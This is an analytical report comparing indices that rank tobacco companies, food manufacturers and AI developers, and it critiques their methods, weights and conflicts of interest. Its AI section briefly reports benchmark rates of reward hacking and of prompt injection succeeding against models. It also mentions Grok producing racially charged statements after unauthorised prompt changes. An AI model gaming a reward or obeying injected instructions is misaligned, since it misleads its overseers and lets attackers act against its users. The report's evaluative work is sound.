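Even a publisher with no tobacco money would struggle to find out whether people who buy reduced-risk products have stopped smoking. The index counts a heated stick as equivalent to one cigarette. If a smoker adds five heated sticks a day to her usual fifteen cigarettes, the company's ratio improves even though her health does not. Tobacco Tactics cites studies from Japan and South Korea that found many people using both. A publisher can't learn this from company sales records and would need to survey users.

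Any ranking also puts some company first. Tobacco Tactics argues that the index helps tobacco companies present themselves as responsible, and that the final report reads like a scorecard despite the foundation's assurance that it would rank companies from "bad" to "less-bad". Listing the worst company first would not help much, because the company listed last could still advertise that it was the least bad. A publisher could reduce the problem by not calling any company a leader until it met a minimum standard.

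Gay questions whether ranking is a good use of the money at all. He calls the index "trickle-down" harm reduction because it informs banks and pension funds, which could pay for their own research, in the hope that smokers will eventually benefit. He would rather spend the money on projects that help smokers directly. His objection applies to any ranking aimed at investors, and its strength depends on whether companies respond to being ranked.

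### A stricter definition of transformation

In a peer-reviewed 2022 paper, *Evaluating tobacco industry 'transformation'*, Edwards, Hoek and colleagues proposed a different test. They define a transforming tobacco company as one making "substantial, rapid and verifiable progress" towards ending its production and sale of conventional products (smoked tobacco and the older kinds of oral tobacco) within five years, in every market where it operates.

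Their rubric has four criteria. The first three are essential, and the fourth counts only if a company meets the others.

| Criterion | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Substantial progress towards eliminating conventional products within five years | No company had promised to end sales in all its markets by any date |
| No obstruction of tobacco control measures anywhere | Companies still opposed them in many countries; three opposed all the main proposals in a New Zealand plan to end smoking |
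| Action to reduce smoking among young people and disadvantaged groups | No company had withdrawn brands popular with these groups |
| Replacement of conventional products with acceptable alternatives | Companies mostly used new products to add to their cigarette revenue |

They concluded that no company was transforming. They say some companies are engaged in "pseudo-transformation", in which a company develops new products and uses the respectability it gains from them to delay laws that would cut smoking.

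They report that Philip Morris International adopted its smoke-free vision in 2016, but its smoked tobacco sales fell at about the same rate from 2017 to 2019 as from 2012 to 2017. If the company kept to its own target for reducing shipments, they would reach zero in 2043, a year later than if it had continued its trend from 2012 to 2019. It has said it will stop selling cigarettes in the United Kingdom within ten years, but it has less than 10% of that market.

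The rubric avoids several of the index's weaknesses. A company cannot pass by buying a competitor or by investing heavily in new products while its cigarette sales hold up. Selling its brands is not enough either, because the researchers want steps that are hard to reverse, such as closing factories and giving up trademarks. Management also has more control over whether to stop making cigarettes than over a sales ratio.

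The index's designers would object that if one company stops selling cigarettes, its customers may buy another company's. The second criterion partly addresses this objection, because taxes and sales restrictions apply to every manufacturer. A company that really wanted to leave the cigarette business would have a commercial reason to support them. Opposing such laws is good evidence against a company's claim to be transforming, but the index gave such opposition no weight.

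The rubric would make a poor ranking, though, because every company fails it. An investor could not use it to distinguish Philip Morris International from Djarum, and a company that halved its cigarette sales in five years might get the same verdict as one that cut them by 1.2% a year, or about 6% in total. The five-year limit is also a judgement, and the researchers accept that some people will want a longer one. A publisher could use the criteria to decide whether any company deserves to be called transforming, and a separate score to show how much progress each has made.

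Edwards and colleagues doubt that a tobacco company could survive by selling new nicotine products only to people who already smoke. Some of those customers would quit and others would die, and nobody would replace them if the company kept its promise not to recruit non-smokers. Several companies would compete for this shrinking market, so shareholders would press managers to go back to cigarettes or find new users. The argument is plausible over several decades but less convincing as a reason to expect failure soon, because the 15 companies still sold almost entirely high-risk products and had very many smokers left to convert.

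The paper is partly connected to the Tobacco Tactics critique. One of its four authors, Anna Gilmore, belongs to the University of Bath's tobacco research group, and she and another author received funding from Bloomberg Philanthropies' campaign against the industry. The paper also uses figures from the index, including the 1.2% yearly decline, while warning that the index lacks independence.

Philip Morris International published a response by its employee Moira Gilchrist, *Review of: "Evaluating tobacco industry 'transformation'"*, which agreed that the definition needed wider debate but rejected the researchers' scepticism about the company's progress. In its own reports, however, the company says it will keep selling cigarettes for as long as there is significant legitimate demand for them, which supports the researchers on the central point.

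## How have food companies been ranked?

The Access to Nutrition Index, also called the Global Index, ranks the world's largest food and drink manufacturers. The Access to Nutrition initiative (ATNi), a Dutch foundation, publishes it. University researchers also use a tool called BIA-Obesity to score food companies, usually one country at a time.

ATNi takes no money from the food industry, so it avoids the conflict of interest that damaged the tobacco index. ATNi's *Global Index 2024 Methodology* (2024) names the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation and the British foreign ministry as the main funders of the latest edition. The index's intended readers include investors, and ATNi says 88 institutions managing more than $21 trillion use its research.

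### What the 2024 index scores

The fifth edition of ATNi's index, *Global Index 2024* (2024), came out in November 2024. It covers 30 companies that together account for about 23% of the world's sales of packaged food and non-alcoholic drinks, and it gives the weights of its eight domains.

| Domain | 2021 weight | 2024 weight | What researchers score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product profile | 20% | 30% | How healthy the products are |
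| Nutrition governance | 12.5% | 15% | Strategy, sales targets, executives' responsibility and pay |
| Affordable nutrition | 15% | 15% | Pricing of healthier products for people on low incomes |
| Responsible marketing | 20% | 15% | Limits on advertising, especially to children |
| Portfolio improvement | 7.5% | 10% | Targets and progress on salt, sugar, fat and whole grains |
| Reporting on healthiness | 7.5% | 5% | How the company defines and discloses its healthier sales |
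| Workforce nutrition | 2.5% | 5% | Healthy food and breastfeeding support for staff |
| Responsible labelling | 10% | 5% | Nutrition information and health claims on packs |

The 2021 weights add up to only 95% because ATNi later dropped some topics, including lobbying.

Outside the product profile, researchers mostly score policies and companies' own accounts of what they do. Each answer earns up to 10 points, which ATNi often multiplies by a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a company's policy on advertising to children covers everyone under 16, which earns 6.66 points. The company decides which products it may advertise by its own nutrition criteria, not a government-endorsed standard, so ATNi halves the score. The policy applies in several of the company's markets but not all, so ATNi multiplies again by 0.75, leaving 2.5 points.

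If Orrin let its marketers advertise any product to children, the first multiplier would be zero, so the age limit would earn no points. This improves on the tobacco checklists, where a company keeps its points for one part of a policy even if another part makes it useless.

No company in the 2024 index had a policy that fully matched the World Health Organization's advice on marketing to children. ATNi found that 17 of the 30 define a child as someone under 13. Only Arla, a Danish dairy cooperative, sets the limit at 18, and it doesn't apply that limit to every kind of marketing.

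### How the product profile works

A *nutrient profile model* is a formula that rates a food by what it contains. ATNi uses the Health Star Rating, which the Australian government developed with industry, health and consumer groups for front-of-pack labels. A product loses credit for energy, salt, sugar and saturated fat, and gains it for fruit, vegetables, protein and fibre. Ratings run from 0.5 to 5, and ATNi calls a product "healthier" if it gets at least 3.5 stars.

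ATNi chooses up to 12 countries for each company and up to five of its best-selling product categories in each country. For the 2024 edition, the George Institute for Global Health, an Australian research organisation, rated more than 52,000 products from those categories. ATNi then weighted the results by sales estimates from Euromonitor, the firm that also scored the tobacco index.

The product profile has two indicators, each worth 15% of the total score. One is the company's average star rating, weighted by sales and doubled to give a score out of 10. The other is the share of its sales that comes from healthier products. Barilla, the Italian pasta maker, averages 3.4 stars and gets 65% of its sales from healthier products. It therefore scores 6.8 on the first indicator, and would score 6.5 on the second if ATNi converts the share proportionally to a score out of 10. Together, these scores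 would add about 2.0 of a possible 3 points to Barilla's total.

The George Institute's *Report on the comparative nutritional profile of food and beverage products* (2024) found that companies' average ratings ranged from 1.0 star at Hershey to 3.8 at Danone. Much of this range reflects the kind of food a company sells. Kellanova, the highest-rated of the companies that mainly sell snacks and sweets, averaged 2.3 stars, while Flora Food, the lowest-rated in the dairy group, averaged 2.6. Managers can't turn a chocolate maker into a yogurt company in a year or two, so they might deserve some allowance under the control rule.

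But recipes also differ a lot within a category. Companies' average ratings ranged from 2.7 to 4.6 stars for breakfast cereals and from 0.9 to 3.5 for soups. ATNi also compares companies within four groups, and these comparisons are a better guide to managers' efforts than the overall ranking. The overall ranking uses one scale for all companies, which suits readers who want to know what companies contribute to people's diets.

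### How sales weighting and the choice of model change a score

Suppose Orrin sells 100 products in three categories. The table shows how many count as healthier under the Health Star Rating and how many pass the WHO's European model, a stricter formula for deciding which foods may be advertised to children.

| Category | Products | Share of sales | Average stars | Healthier (Health Star) | Pass (WHO Europe) |
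|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yogurt | 20 | 60% | 4.0 | 15 | 6 |
| Cereals | 30 | 10% | 3.0 | 12 | 3 |
| Biscuits | 50 | 30% | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |

If every product counts equally, 30% of Orrin's range is healthier and the average rating is 2.45 stars. Weighted by sales, the healthier share is 0.6 × 75% + 0.1 × 40% + 0.3 × 6%, or about 51%, and the average is 3.15 stars. Orrin's product profile then adds 1.7 points to its total instead of 1.2. Weighting by sales is better because otherwise a company could improve its score by launching healthy products that few people buy.

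Under the WHO model, only 19% of Orrin's sales would qualify. Using that figure for the second indicator would lower Orrin's overall score by about half a point without any change in its food.

ATNi's weighting is limited because ATNi has sales estimates for categories but not for individual products. It would assume that 75% of Orrin's yogurt sales are healthy because 75% of the yogurts are. If the five sugary yogurts brought in half of yogurt sales, the healthier share of Orrin's total sales would be 36%, not 51%.

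The models also give very different totals for the 30 real companies.

| Model and threshold | Share of sales that qualifies |
|---|---|
| Health Star Rating, 3.5 or more | 34% |
| UK model, not high in fat, salt or sugar | 34% |
| Nutri-Score (a European label), A or B | 14% |
| Nutri-Score, A to C | 38% |
| WHO Europe, eligible for advertising to children | 15% |

A model's threshold for "healthy" can matter as much as its formula. Counting Nutri-Score's C grade as healthy, for example, nearly triples the share of food that qualifies. Models with similar totals can also disagree about individual foods. In a comparison that ATNi reports, the Health Star Rating, Nutri-Score and the UK model agreed only 77% of the time.

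ATNi asked 86 experts from 14 countries which models companies should use for public reporting, and they favoured the Health Star Rating, Nutri-Score and a British model. According to ATNi (2024), six companies now use a government-endorsed model to report what share of their global sales comes from healthier products, and all six started after the 2021 index. Readers can compare these figures directly only if the companies use the same model.

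### Has the food become healthier?

ATNi reports that sales from healthier products have risen in each of the last three editions.

| | 2018 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 22 | 25 | 30 |
| Products that are healthier | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Sales from healthier products | 21% | 27% | 34% |
| Average stars, weighted by sales | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

The other rows show no improvement in the average rating, and the George Institute concluded that the average healthiness of the companies' products had not changed since 2021. This makes it doubtful that the rise in healthier sales is a sign of an important but slow shift in the market, as ATNi suggests it could be. Small recipe changes could explain both results, since moving a popular product from just below 3.5 stars to just above it moves all of its sales into the healthier group.

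The change in method may also explain the rise. The 2024 edition used a different mix of countries and a revised Health Star formula. It also added seven companies, including Barilla, at 65%. ATNi could test how much of the rise is real by recalculating the figures for the 23 companies in both of the last two editions, using the same countries and formula.

ATNi's *Global Index 2027 Methodology* (2026) reduces the next edition to 25 companies. Those leaving include Hershey, which had the joint lowest rating in 2024, and Keurig Dr Pepper, which had the lowest rating among the drinks companies. The average could therefore rise without any change in recipes.

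Nine of the 30 companies get at least half of their sales from healthier products, the level that ATNi wants the industry to reach by 2030. Danone, FrieslandCampina and Arla took the top three places in 2024 (ESM Magazine, 2024). All three sell mainly dairy products.

### Marketing formula milk

Danone and FrieslandCampina also sell infant formula. In 1981 the World Health Assembly, which governs the WHO, adopted an international code that restricts the marketing of breast-milk substitutes, because advertising can persuade mothers to give up breastfeeding. Each government decides how much of the code to write into law.

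ATNi scores companies against the code itself and later Assembly resolutions, even where national law is weaker. Its *CF Index 2024*, on foods for infants and young children, states that ATNi does not assess compliance with local laws. This is consistent with the control rule because a weak formula law does not force a company to advertise, whereas a ban on e-cigarettes prevents a tobacco company from taking a step that would raise its score.

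ATNi also studies companies' conduct. Researchers use a standard monitoring protocol, NetCode, to look for breaches of the code on product labels, in online shops, and in traditional and online media. ATNi's *BMS Index 2024* gives the results for Danone in four countries.

| Country | Breaches found | Formula labels checked | Share of Danone's global formula sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 51 | 12 | 42% |
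| Germany | 80 | 35 | 1.5% |
| Indonesia | 148 | 20 | 11% |
| United States | 11 | 4 | 1% |

The counts are a poor way to compare countries, because researchers who check more labels will probably find more breaches. But 290 breaches are good evidence that Danone's marketing falls well short of the code. A researcher who had read only the company's policies would have missed them.

The 2024 index deducts up to 1.5 points from the total of a company that sells these products. Up to 1 point of that deduction depends on the company's score for marketing formula. Danone scored 23.5%, so it lost 0.765 points. A company loses another half point if it sells complementary foods, such as purées, for babies under six months, or has no clear commitment not to.

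| Company | Before | Deduction | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danone | 7.41 | 1.27 | 6.1 |
| FrieslandCampina | 6.23 | 0.63 | 5.6 |
| Nestlé | 4.91 | 1.29 | 3.6 |
| Yili | 4.33 | 1.00 | 3.3 |
| Kraft Heinz | 3.52 | 0.50 | 3.0 |
| Lactalis | 2.17 | 1.50 | 0.7 |

Deducting points is sensible because companies that sell no baby food neither gain nor lose. But the maximum deduction is too small to affect the top of the table. If Danone had scored zero for its formula marketing and lost the full 1.5 points, it would still have come first with 5.9. Lactalis, a French dairy company, did lose 1.5 points, which was more than two thirds of its total.

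### When the law takes over

ATNi says it considers only efforts that go beyond what the law requires, but it applies this principle in some domains and not others. It does apply it to nutrition information on the back of packs, which was once voluntary but is now required by 92 of the WHO's member states. ATNi scores a company's labelling only in markets without such a law, and removes the indicator if the company has no such markets. It treats health claims on packs in a similar way.

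Suppose Orrin and an invented rival, Vayle Foods, have the same front-of-pack labels. Orrin follows the international guidelines on nutrition information and those on health claims, while Vayle follows neither. Then every country where they operate makes both sets of guidelines law.

| | Orrin before | Vayle before | Both after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-of-pack labels | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Nutrition information | 10 | 0 | Removed |
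| Health claims | 10 | 0 | Removed |
| Domain score out of 10 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| Points added to the total | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

Orrin's score falls by 0.17 points even though the company changed nothing, while Vayle's rises by 0.17 because governments forced it to catch up. ATNi acknowledges that removing an indicator can give a company a slight advantage.

ATNi treats recipes differently. In 2018 the UK introduced a levy on soft drinks with at least 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, and many manufacturers cut sugar to avoid it. If Orrin cuts a drink's sugar from 10 grams to 4.9 to avoid the levy, Orrin gets the same credit under the Health Star formula as if it had acted from conviction. The cut is still partly management's choice, because the company could have kept the sugar and paid the levy.

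### Scoring companies one country at a time

INFORMAS, an international network of food researchers, developed BIA-Obesity (Business Impact Assessment on Obesity and Population-Level Nutrition) to assess what companies do in a particular country, which a global index can miss. It covers supermarkets and fast-food chains as well as manufacturers, in six domains: corporate strategy, product formulation, labelling, promotion, accessibility (including price), and relationships with other organisations.

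Researchers choose the companies, collect their public documents, ask the companies for more information and score them. They then discuss recommendations with the companies, send them their results privately, and publish the results. The American study *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)-authorized retailers received a low score* lists these steps but left out all contact with companies for lack of time and money.

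Companies often decline to take part. In Malaysia, researchers selected 33 companies, and 6 agreed to provide more information, according to *Benchmarking the transparency, comprehensiveness and specificity of population nutrition commitments*. A panel with at least five experts for each domain still scored all 33.

Food companies usually score low, though their scores vary widely. In Canada, *Food and beverage manufacturing and retailing company policies and commitments* gave manufacturers between 18 and 75 out of 100, with a median of 49. The median for retailers was 22. *Assessment of the Commitments and Performance of the European Food Industry* gave manufacturers in Europe between 1% and 62%, with a median of 35%. The gap between the manufacturers' medians may partly reflect the method, because the Canadian researchers invited companies to add to the evidence, while the European scores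 use only public information.

In the European study, companies' promises were weakest on accessibility. The median food manufacturer scored 2% in that area, compared with 70% for corporate strategy. Companies can declare an interest in nutrition without spending much, but making healthier products cheaper could reduce their profits.

Repeated assessments can show whether policies improve. *Benchmarking the Nutrition-Related Policies and Commitments of Major Food Companies in Australia* found that by 2018, 26 of 34 companies had committed to reducing ingredients such as salt and sugar. Deakin University (2024) reported an average score of 50 out of 100, up from 42 five years earlier.

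### Do companies with good policies sell healthier food?

BIA-Obesity mainly measures companies' commitments, so some researchers have also examined their practices. *Benchmarking the nutrition-related commitments and practices of major Belgian food companies* drew on the WHO's European nutrient model to assess both. *Benchmarking the nutrition-related commitments and practices of major French food companies* found much room for improvement in commitments and practices, especially practices related to recipes and promotion. It recommended that later assessments use more performance measures.

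Setting the European policy scores beside the Health Star results gives a rough test of whether the two go together.

| Company | BIA-Obesity score, Europe, 2020 | Average stars in the 2024 index |
|---|---|---|
| Danone | 62% | 3.8 |
| Coca-Cola | 59% | 2.1 |
| Kellogg (later Kellanova) | 39% | 2.3 |
| Ferrero | 35% | 1.0 |
| Lactalis | 2% | At least 2.6 |

Lactalis had almost no published policies but sold healthier products than Coca-Cola, which had some of the best policies. Five companies are too few to establish a pattern, and the two columns cover different years and countries. Still, when any two of these companies are compared, the one with the better policy score often sold the less healthy products.

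The 2024 index shows the same gap between Danone and Yili, a Chinese dairy company. Yili had the highest share of sales from healthier products in the index, at 78%, and both companies' products averaged at least 3.5 stars. The published figures imply that each company got at most 2.3 points for its products. Before the formula deduction, Danone therefore got at least 5.1 of the 7 points available in the other domains, while Yili got at most 2.1. Nearly all of Danone's lead came from its policies, disclosures and reported practices.

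Policies may still matter, because a company that now sells healthy food for commercial reasons could change its range when tastes change. But the comparison supports ATNi's decision to raise the weight of the product profile, and suggests that readers should look at the product results separately from the total.

### Is it a mistake to work with the industry?

ATNi invites companies to submit evidence, shows them its preliminary assessments and accepts more evidence before it finalizes the scores. In 2024, 25 of the 30 companies took part. ATNi acknowledges that companies that participate less tend to score lower, as they do in the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

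A more serious problem is that outsiders can't check scores that rely on confidential evidence. Companies can submit documents to ATNi under a confidentiality agreement, and on many indicators this evidence still earns 80% of the points. ATNi allows this so that it can learn about practices companies haven't published, while still giving them a reason to publish. It could publish two scores for each company, one with the confidential evidence and one without.

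ATNi has some good answers to these objections. If a company doesn't take part, ATNi's researchers search public sources for information about it, and its products are rated even if it refuses to supply data. ATNi also stopped giving companies credit for teaching consumers about nutrition, because of the risk of a conflict of interest. The 2027 edition will rely less on companies' own accounts. ATNi is cutting the indicators on policies and reporting from 46 to 18 and adding independent assessments of retail prices and online marketing to children.

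Another doubt is whether food companies can afford to change. In *Worth a read* (2025), Marion Nestle, an American nutrition researcher with no connection to the company Nestlé, welcomed the 2024 index but asked how companies could take bolder action when they put returns to investors first. ATNi's report cites a preliminary analysis in which companies with broad, healthier product ranges had average operating margins of 15.2%, against 13.4% for their peers. This is weak evidence that healthier food increases profits, because more profitable companies may have more money to develop or buy healthier brands.

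ATNi says voluntary action has been insufficient, and it calls for compulsory front-of-pack labels, limits on marketing and higher prices for unhealthy products. Companies can lobby against all of these measures without losing points in the 2024 index. ATNi removed its lobbying indicators because it thought it could not assess lobbying properly with only a few questions. It had used more than 50 in a separate study in 2022.

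## How have AI developers been ranked?

AI models have no equivalent of a food ingredients label, so rankings of AI developers depend heavily on what the companies publish about themselves. The broadest of these rankings is the AI Safety Index. In its first edition, in November 2024, seven experts assessed six companies. In early December 2026, the latest edition listed on the Future of Life Institute's home page was the fourth, from July 2026.

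### The July 2026 results

The Future of Life Institute published these results for nine companies.

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
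| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The six domains contain 37 indicators.

| Domain | Indicators | What reviewers look at |
|---|---|---|
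| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing, rewards for reporting flaws |
| Current harms | 9 | Benchmarks, watermarks, privacy, safety incidents, military work |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How a company's published policy identifies, measures, reduces and governs risk |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling very advanced AI, monitoring of models in internal use, safety research |
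| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure and whistleblowing |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published instructions to models, voluntary pledges, incident reports, lobbying |

Four of the seven reviewers are university researchers in machine learning, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Robert Trager of Oxford works on AI governance, Yi Zeng runs an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. All seven reviewers grade against written standards. In governance, for example, an A requires "clear, enforceable accountability across all levels", and an F means a company has no credible system of accountability. The six domains count equally, so the four indicators on whistleblowing and legal structure together carry as much weight as the ten on information sharing.

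The institute argues that readers need the index so that they don't have to rely on companies' own assurances while the technology and the harm it causes are both growing. It made existential safety a separate domain because the main governance frameworks do not explicitly cover it. No company got more than a D+ in that domain, although the institute's summary lists the highest grade as C-.

### What separated the companies

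The largest gap between companies ranked next to each other is 0.69 points, between Google DeepMind and Meta. In risk assessment, the three leaders describe in detail how they tested their models and what they concluded. Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts examine whether Claude Opus 4.7 could help someone make known weapons. It also tested versions of the model without the usual refusals. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with scientists who have doctorates, and outside organisations, including a US government body, also tested the model. xAI published some test scores for Grok 4.1 but did not assign the model a risk level. The Future of Life Institute found no published tests for biological, chemical or cyber risks from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

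Z.ai reported that its GLM-5 model scored 43.2% on CyberGym, which tests whether AI can find vulnerabilities in real software. Anthropic uses CyberGym in its risk assessment, but the institute did not accept Z.ai's result as evidence that Z.ai had assessed risk. That seems right, because a test score is a safety measure only if a worrying result would change what the company does, and Z.ai presented its score as an achievement.

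The reviewers also criticized the top-ranked companies. One reviewer thought that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and don't explain how they choose which risks to test for. Reviewers questioned whether outside testing is independent, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay the testers.

Five companies have published safety frameworks, and they disagree about how much harm counts as severe or catastrophic.

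| Company | Harm the framework is meant to prevent | Grade for frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (compliance framework) | More than 50 deaths in one incident, or $1 billion in damage | B- |
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe" harm, with no figure | C |
| Meta | Catastrophic outcomes that it describes in words | C- |
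| xAI | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of attack | D |

xAI's definition covers much smaller disasters than OpenAI's, yet its grade is lower. Reviewers marked xAI down because its framework has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about releasing the model. They were right to care more about this than about the figure, since a threshold that triggers nothing protects nobody.

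Going by the letter grades, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI comes more from governance than from any other domain. They are the only two companies that have published a whistleblowing policy, but reviewers also considered how companies treat employees who speak up. Meta's policy was reasonably good, but its grade suffered because it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids someone to criticise the company. Reviewers disagreed about how to interpret the little evidence they had on DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found almost nothing to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation there.

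In information sharing, Anthropic is the only company that publishes both its *system prompts*, which are the standing instructions its apps give the model, and a detailed description of how its models should behave. Its published prompts leave out the descriptions of the tools that the model can use. OpenAI publishes a description of about 28,000 words but no system prompts. xAI publishes no description, but it began publishing some of its prompts after two unauthorised changes to its prompts in 2025, one of which led its model Grok to make racially charged statements. The other six companies publish neither.

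The companies' scores differed least on existential safety. The reviewers found that even the top three had no explicit strategy for controlling very advanced AI. These three scored higher than the rest only because they do more relevant research and give more support to outside researchers. One reviewer rejected a main line of that research, *interpretability*, which studies what happens inside a model, arguing that "detection is not prevention". Finding a dangerous tendency doesn't remove it, but a company that finds one before release can still hold the model back. The criticism is stronger when the company hasn't said what it would do after finding one.

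### Who answers the survey?

The same number of companies answered the institute's survey in each of the last two editions, although the second ranking had one more company.

| Edition | Companies ranked | Companies that answered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 8 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai |
| July 2026 | 9 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai |

Cumming called the five replies in December 2025 "a win for transparency". xAI had answered in every edition before July 2026.

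Honest answers can hurt the company that gives them. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that no written policy requires it to notify any outside body of a serious incident. It was also the only company to disclose how outside testing relates to its own use of a model, saying that some testing finished only after broad internal use had begun. The institute then recommended that OpenAI assess the risks earlier. A competitor with the same practice could have avoided this criticism by not disclosing it.

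Some survey replies also gave little information. Google DeepMind and Z.ai both answered that their whistleblowing arrangements had not changed since the previous year, which let them skip the rest of that part of the survey. Anthropic said it had put most of its safety framework into practice. The institute lists Meta's framework as equally far along and those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind as still in progress, but outsiders cannot check most of this.

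### Three narrower rankings

SaferAI's method for scoring published safety frameworks has four parts: identifying risks, deciding how much risk is acceptable, reducing it, and making someone responsible for it. These are also the four indicators in the safety frameworks domain of the AI Safety Index.

In the second and most distinctive part of its method, SaferAI checks whether a company pairs each warning sign with a required response. The warning sign is a *key risk indicator*, a measurement that shows a danger is approaching. The response is a *key control indicator*, a measurement that shows whether the protection works. For example, a company might promise that if a model completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks, the company will not release it until its safeguards block 99% of harmful requests in a test. An outsider could check both numbers. Most real frameworks are vaguer. OpenAI's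 framework describes its capability levels mainly in words and doesn't clearly link them to particular tests. Meta sets measurable steps for cyber risks but discloses no performance thresholds for chemical and biological ones.

SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. They are useful for finding out what a company has promised, but not whether it keeps its promises.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from Stanford University, scored 13 companies, including the image-generation company Midjourney for the first time, on 100 indicators of disclosure in its December 2025 edition. The researchers raised the standard for several indicators so that companies could no longer earn points on them for disclosures of little practical use. The mean score was 41 out of 100, and IBM came first.

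A high score isn't evidence of safety, because a developer that openly described weak safety testing could outscore one that tested thoroughly and published little.

Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch alone. He evaluated in technical detail what leading developers were doing to avert catastrophic risks, and kept a record of the safety research they published. He also ran a companion site, AI Safety Claims, about companies' statements on the safety of their models. Updates to both sites ended in September 2025, but the institute filled the gaps in the research record and still used it for its existential safety domain in July 2026. One knowledgeable person can therefore produce a ranking that larger organisations rely on, but the ranking depends on that person continuing the work.

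### Where the rankings disagree

Some rankings disagree because their publishers include different companies. IBM leads *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* but does not appear in the AI Safety Index, which concentrates on developers of the most capable models. A business considering IBM as a supplier could therefore learn nothing about its safety practices from the second index.

SaferAI and the institute's panel agree that Anthropic and OpenAI have the two best safety frameworks among the companies they both assessed, but they disagree about the order of Google DeepMind's and Meta's.

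There is more disagreement between the AI Safety Index and tests of the models themselves. The Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers results from four sets of benchmarks:

- *HELM Safety* combines five tests on subjects such as violence, fraud and discrimination.
- *AIR-Bench* measures how many of 5,694 improper requests a model refuses.
- *TrustLLM* covers six qualities, including truthfulness and privacy.
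- The *CAIS dashboard*, from the Center for AI Safety, has six tests, including one of whether a model lies under pressure.

| Company | Current harms grade | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | CAIS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI | C | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| Meta | D- | – | – | – | – |
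| Z.ai | C- | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | C- | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| xAI | F | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek | D- | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| Mistral | F | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

Alibaba Cloud has the best result on HELM Safety and Z.ai has the best on AIR-Bench, but both got a D- overall. xAI matches Google DeepMind on three of the benchmarks and beats it on the fourth, but got an F for current harms while Google DeepMind got a C. The difference must come from evidence outside the benchmarks, especially people's use of Grok to make sexual images of children.

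A newer ranking measures how models behave when they act as autonomous agents. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in late 2026 with 17 benchmarks. One measures *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time, compared with 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, did best against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Attackers succeeded against it 2.3% of the time.

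Google had the most resistant model on one test and one of the worst results on another, but these were different models, so a customer would learn little about either from a single grade for the developer. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It has developed new benchmarks with Nvidia, which is a possible conflict of interest, but an Nvidia model did worst on prompt injection, at 94.3%.

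### How much does the AI Safety Index rely on documents?

The 37 indicators can be sorted roughly by the main kind of evidence each one uses. The shares below are calculated on the assumption that reviewers weight the indicators in each domain equally.

| Main evidence | Indicators | Share of the overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' documents, statements and pledges | 25 | 71% |
| Conduct, products and research that outsiders can observe | 8 | 22% |
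| Benchmark results | 4 | 7% |

The eight indicators in the second group cover incidents, military work, watermarks, protection against users who retrain a model to remove its safeguards, published safety research, support for outside researchers, treatment of whistleblowers, and lobbying. Another researcher might move a few indicators between groups, but documents would still account for most of the score.

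A high score is therefore better evidence that a company has thought about safety and explained its approach than that its products are safe. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) likewise warns that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, sees a contradiction in the top-ranked company facing questions about an attack on a school. Much of the contradiction disappears if first place means the best-documented safety practices. But the institute also grades military work, so its critics can fairly ask why that work counted for so little.

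Documents still have some value as evidence. Outsiders can find mistakes in a company's test methods if it publishes them, and employees and regulators can hold it to a written promise. But good documents are much easier to produce than good conduct, and a company's score on the index doesn't always show which of the two it has worked on.

### Problems with the benchmark results

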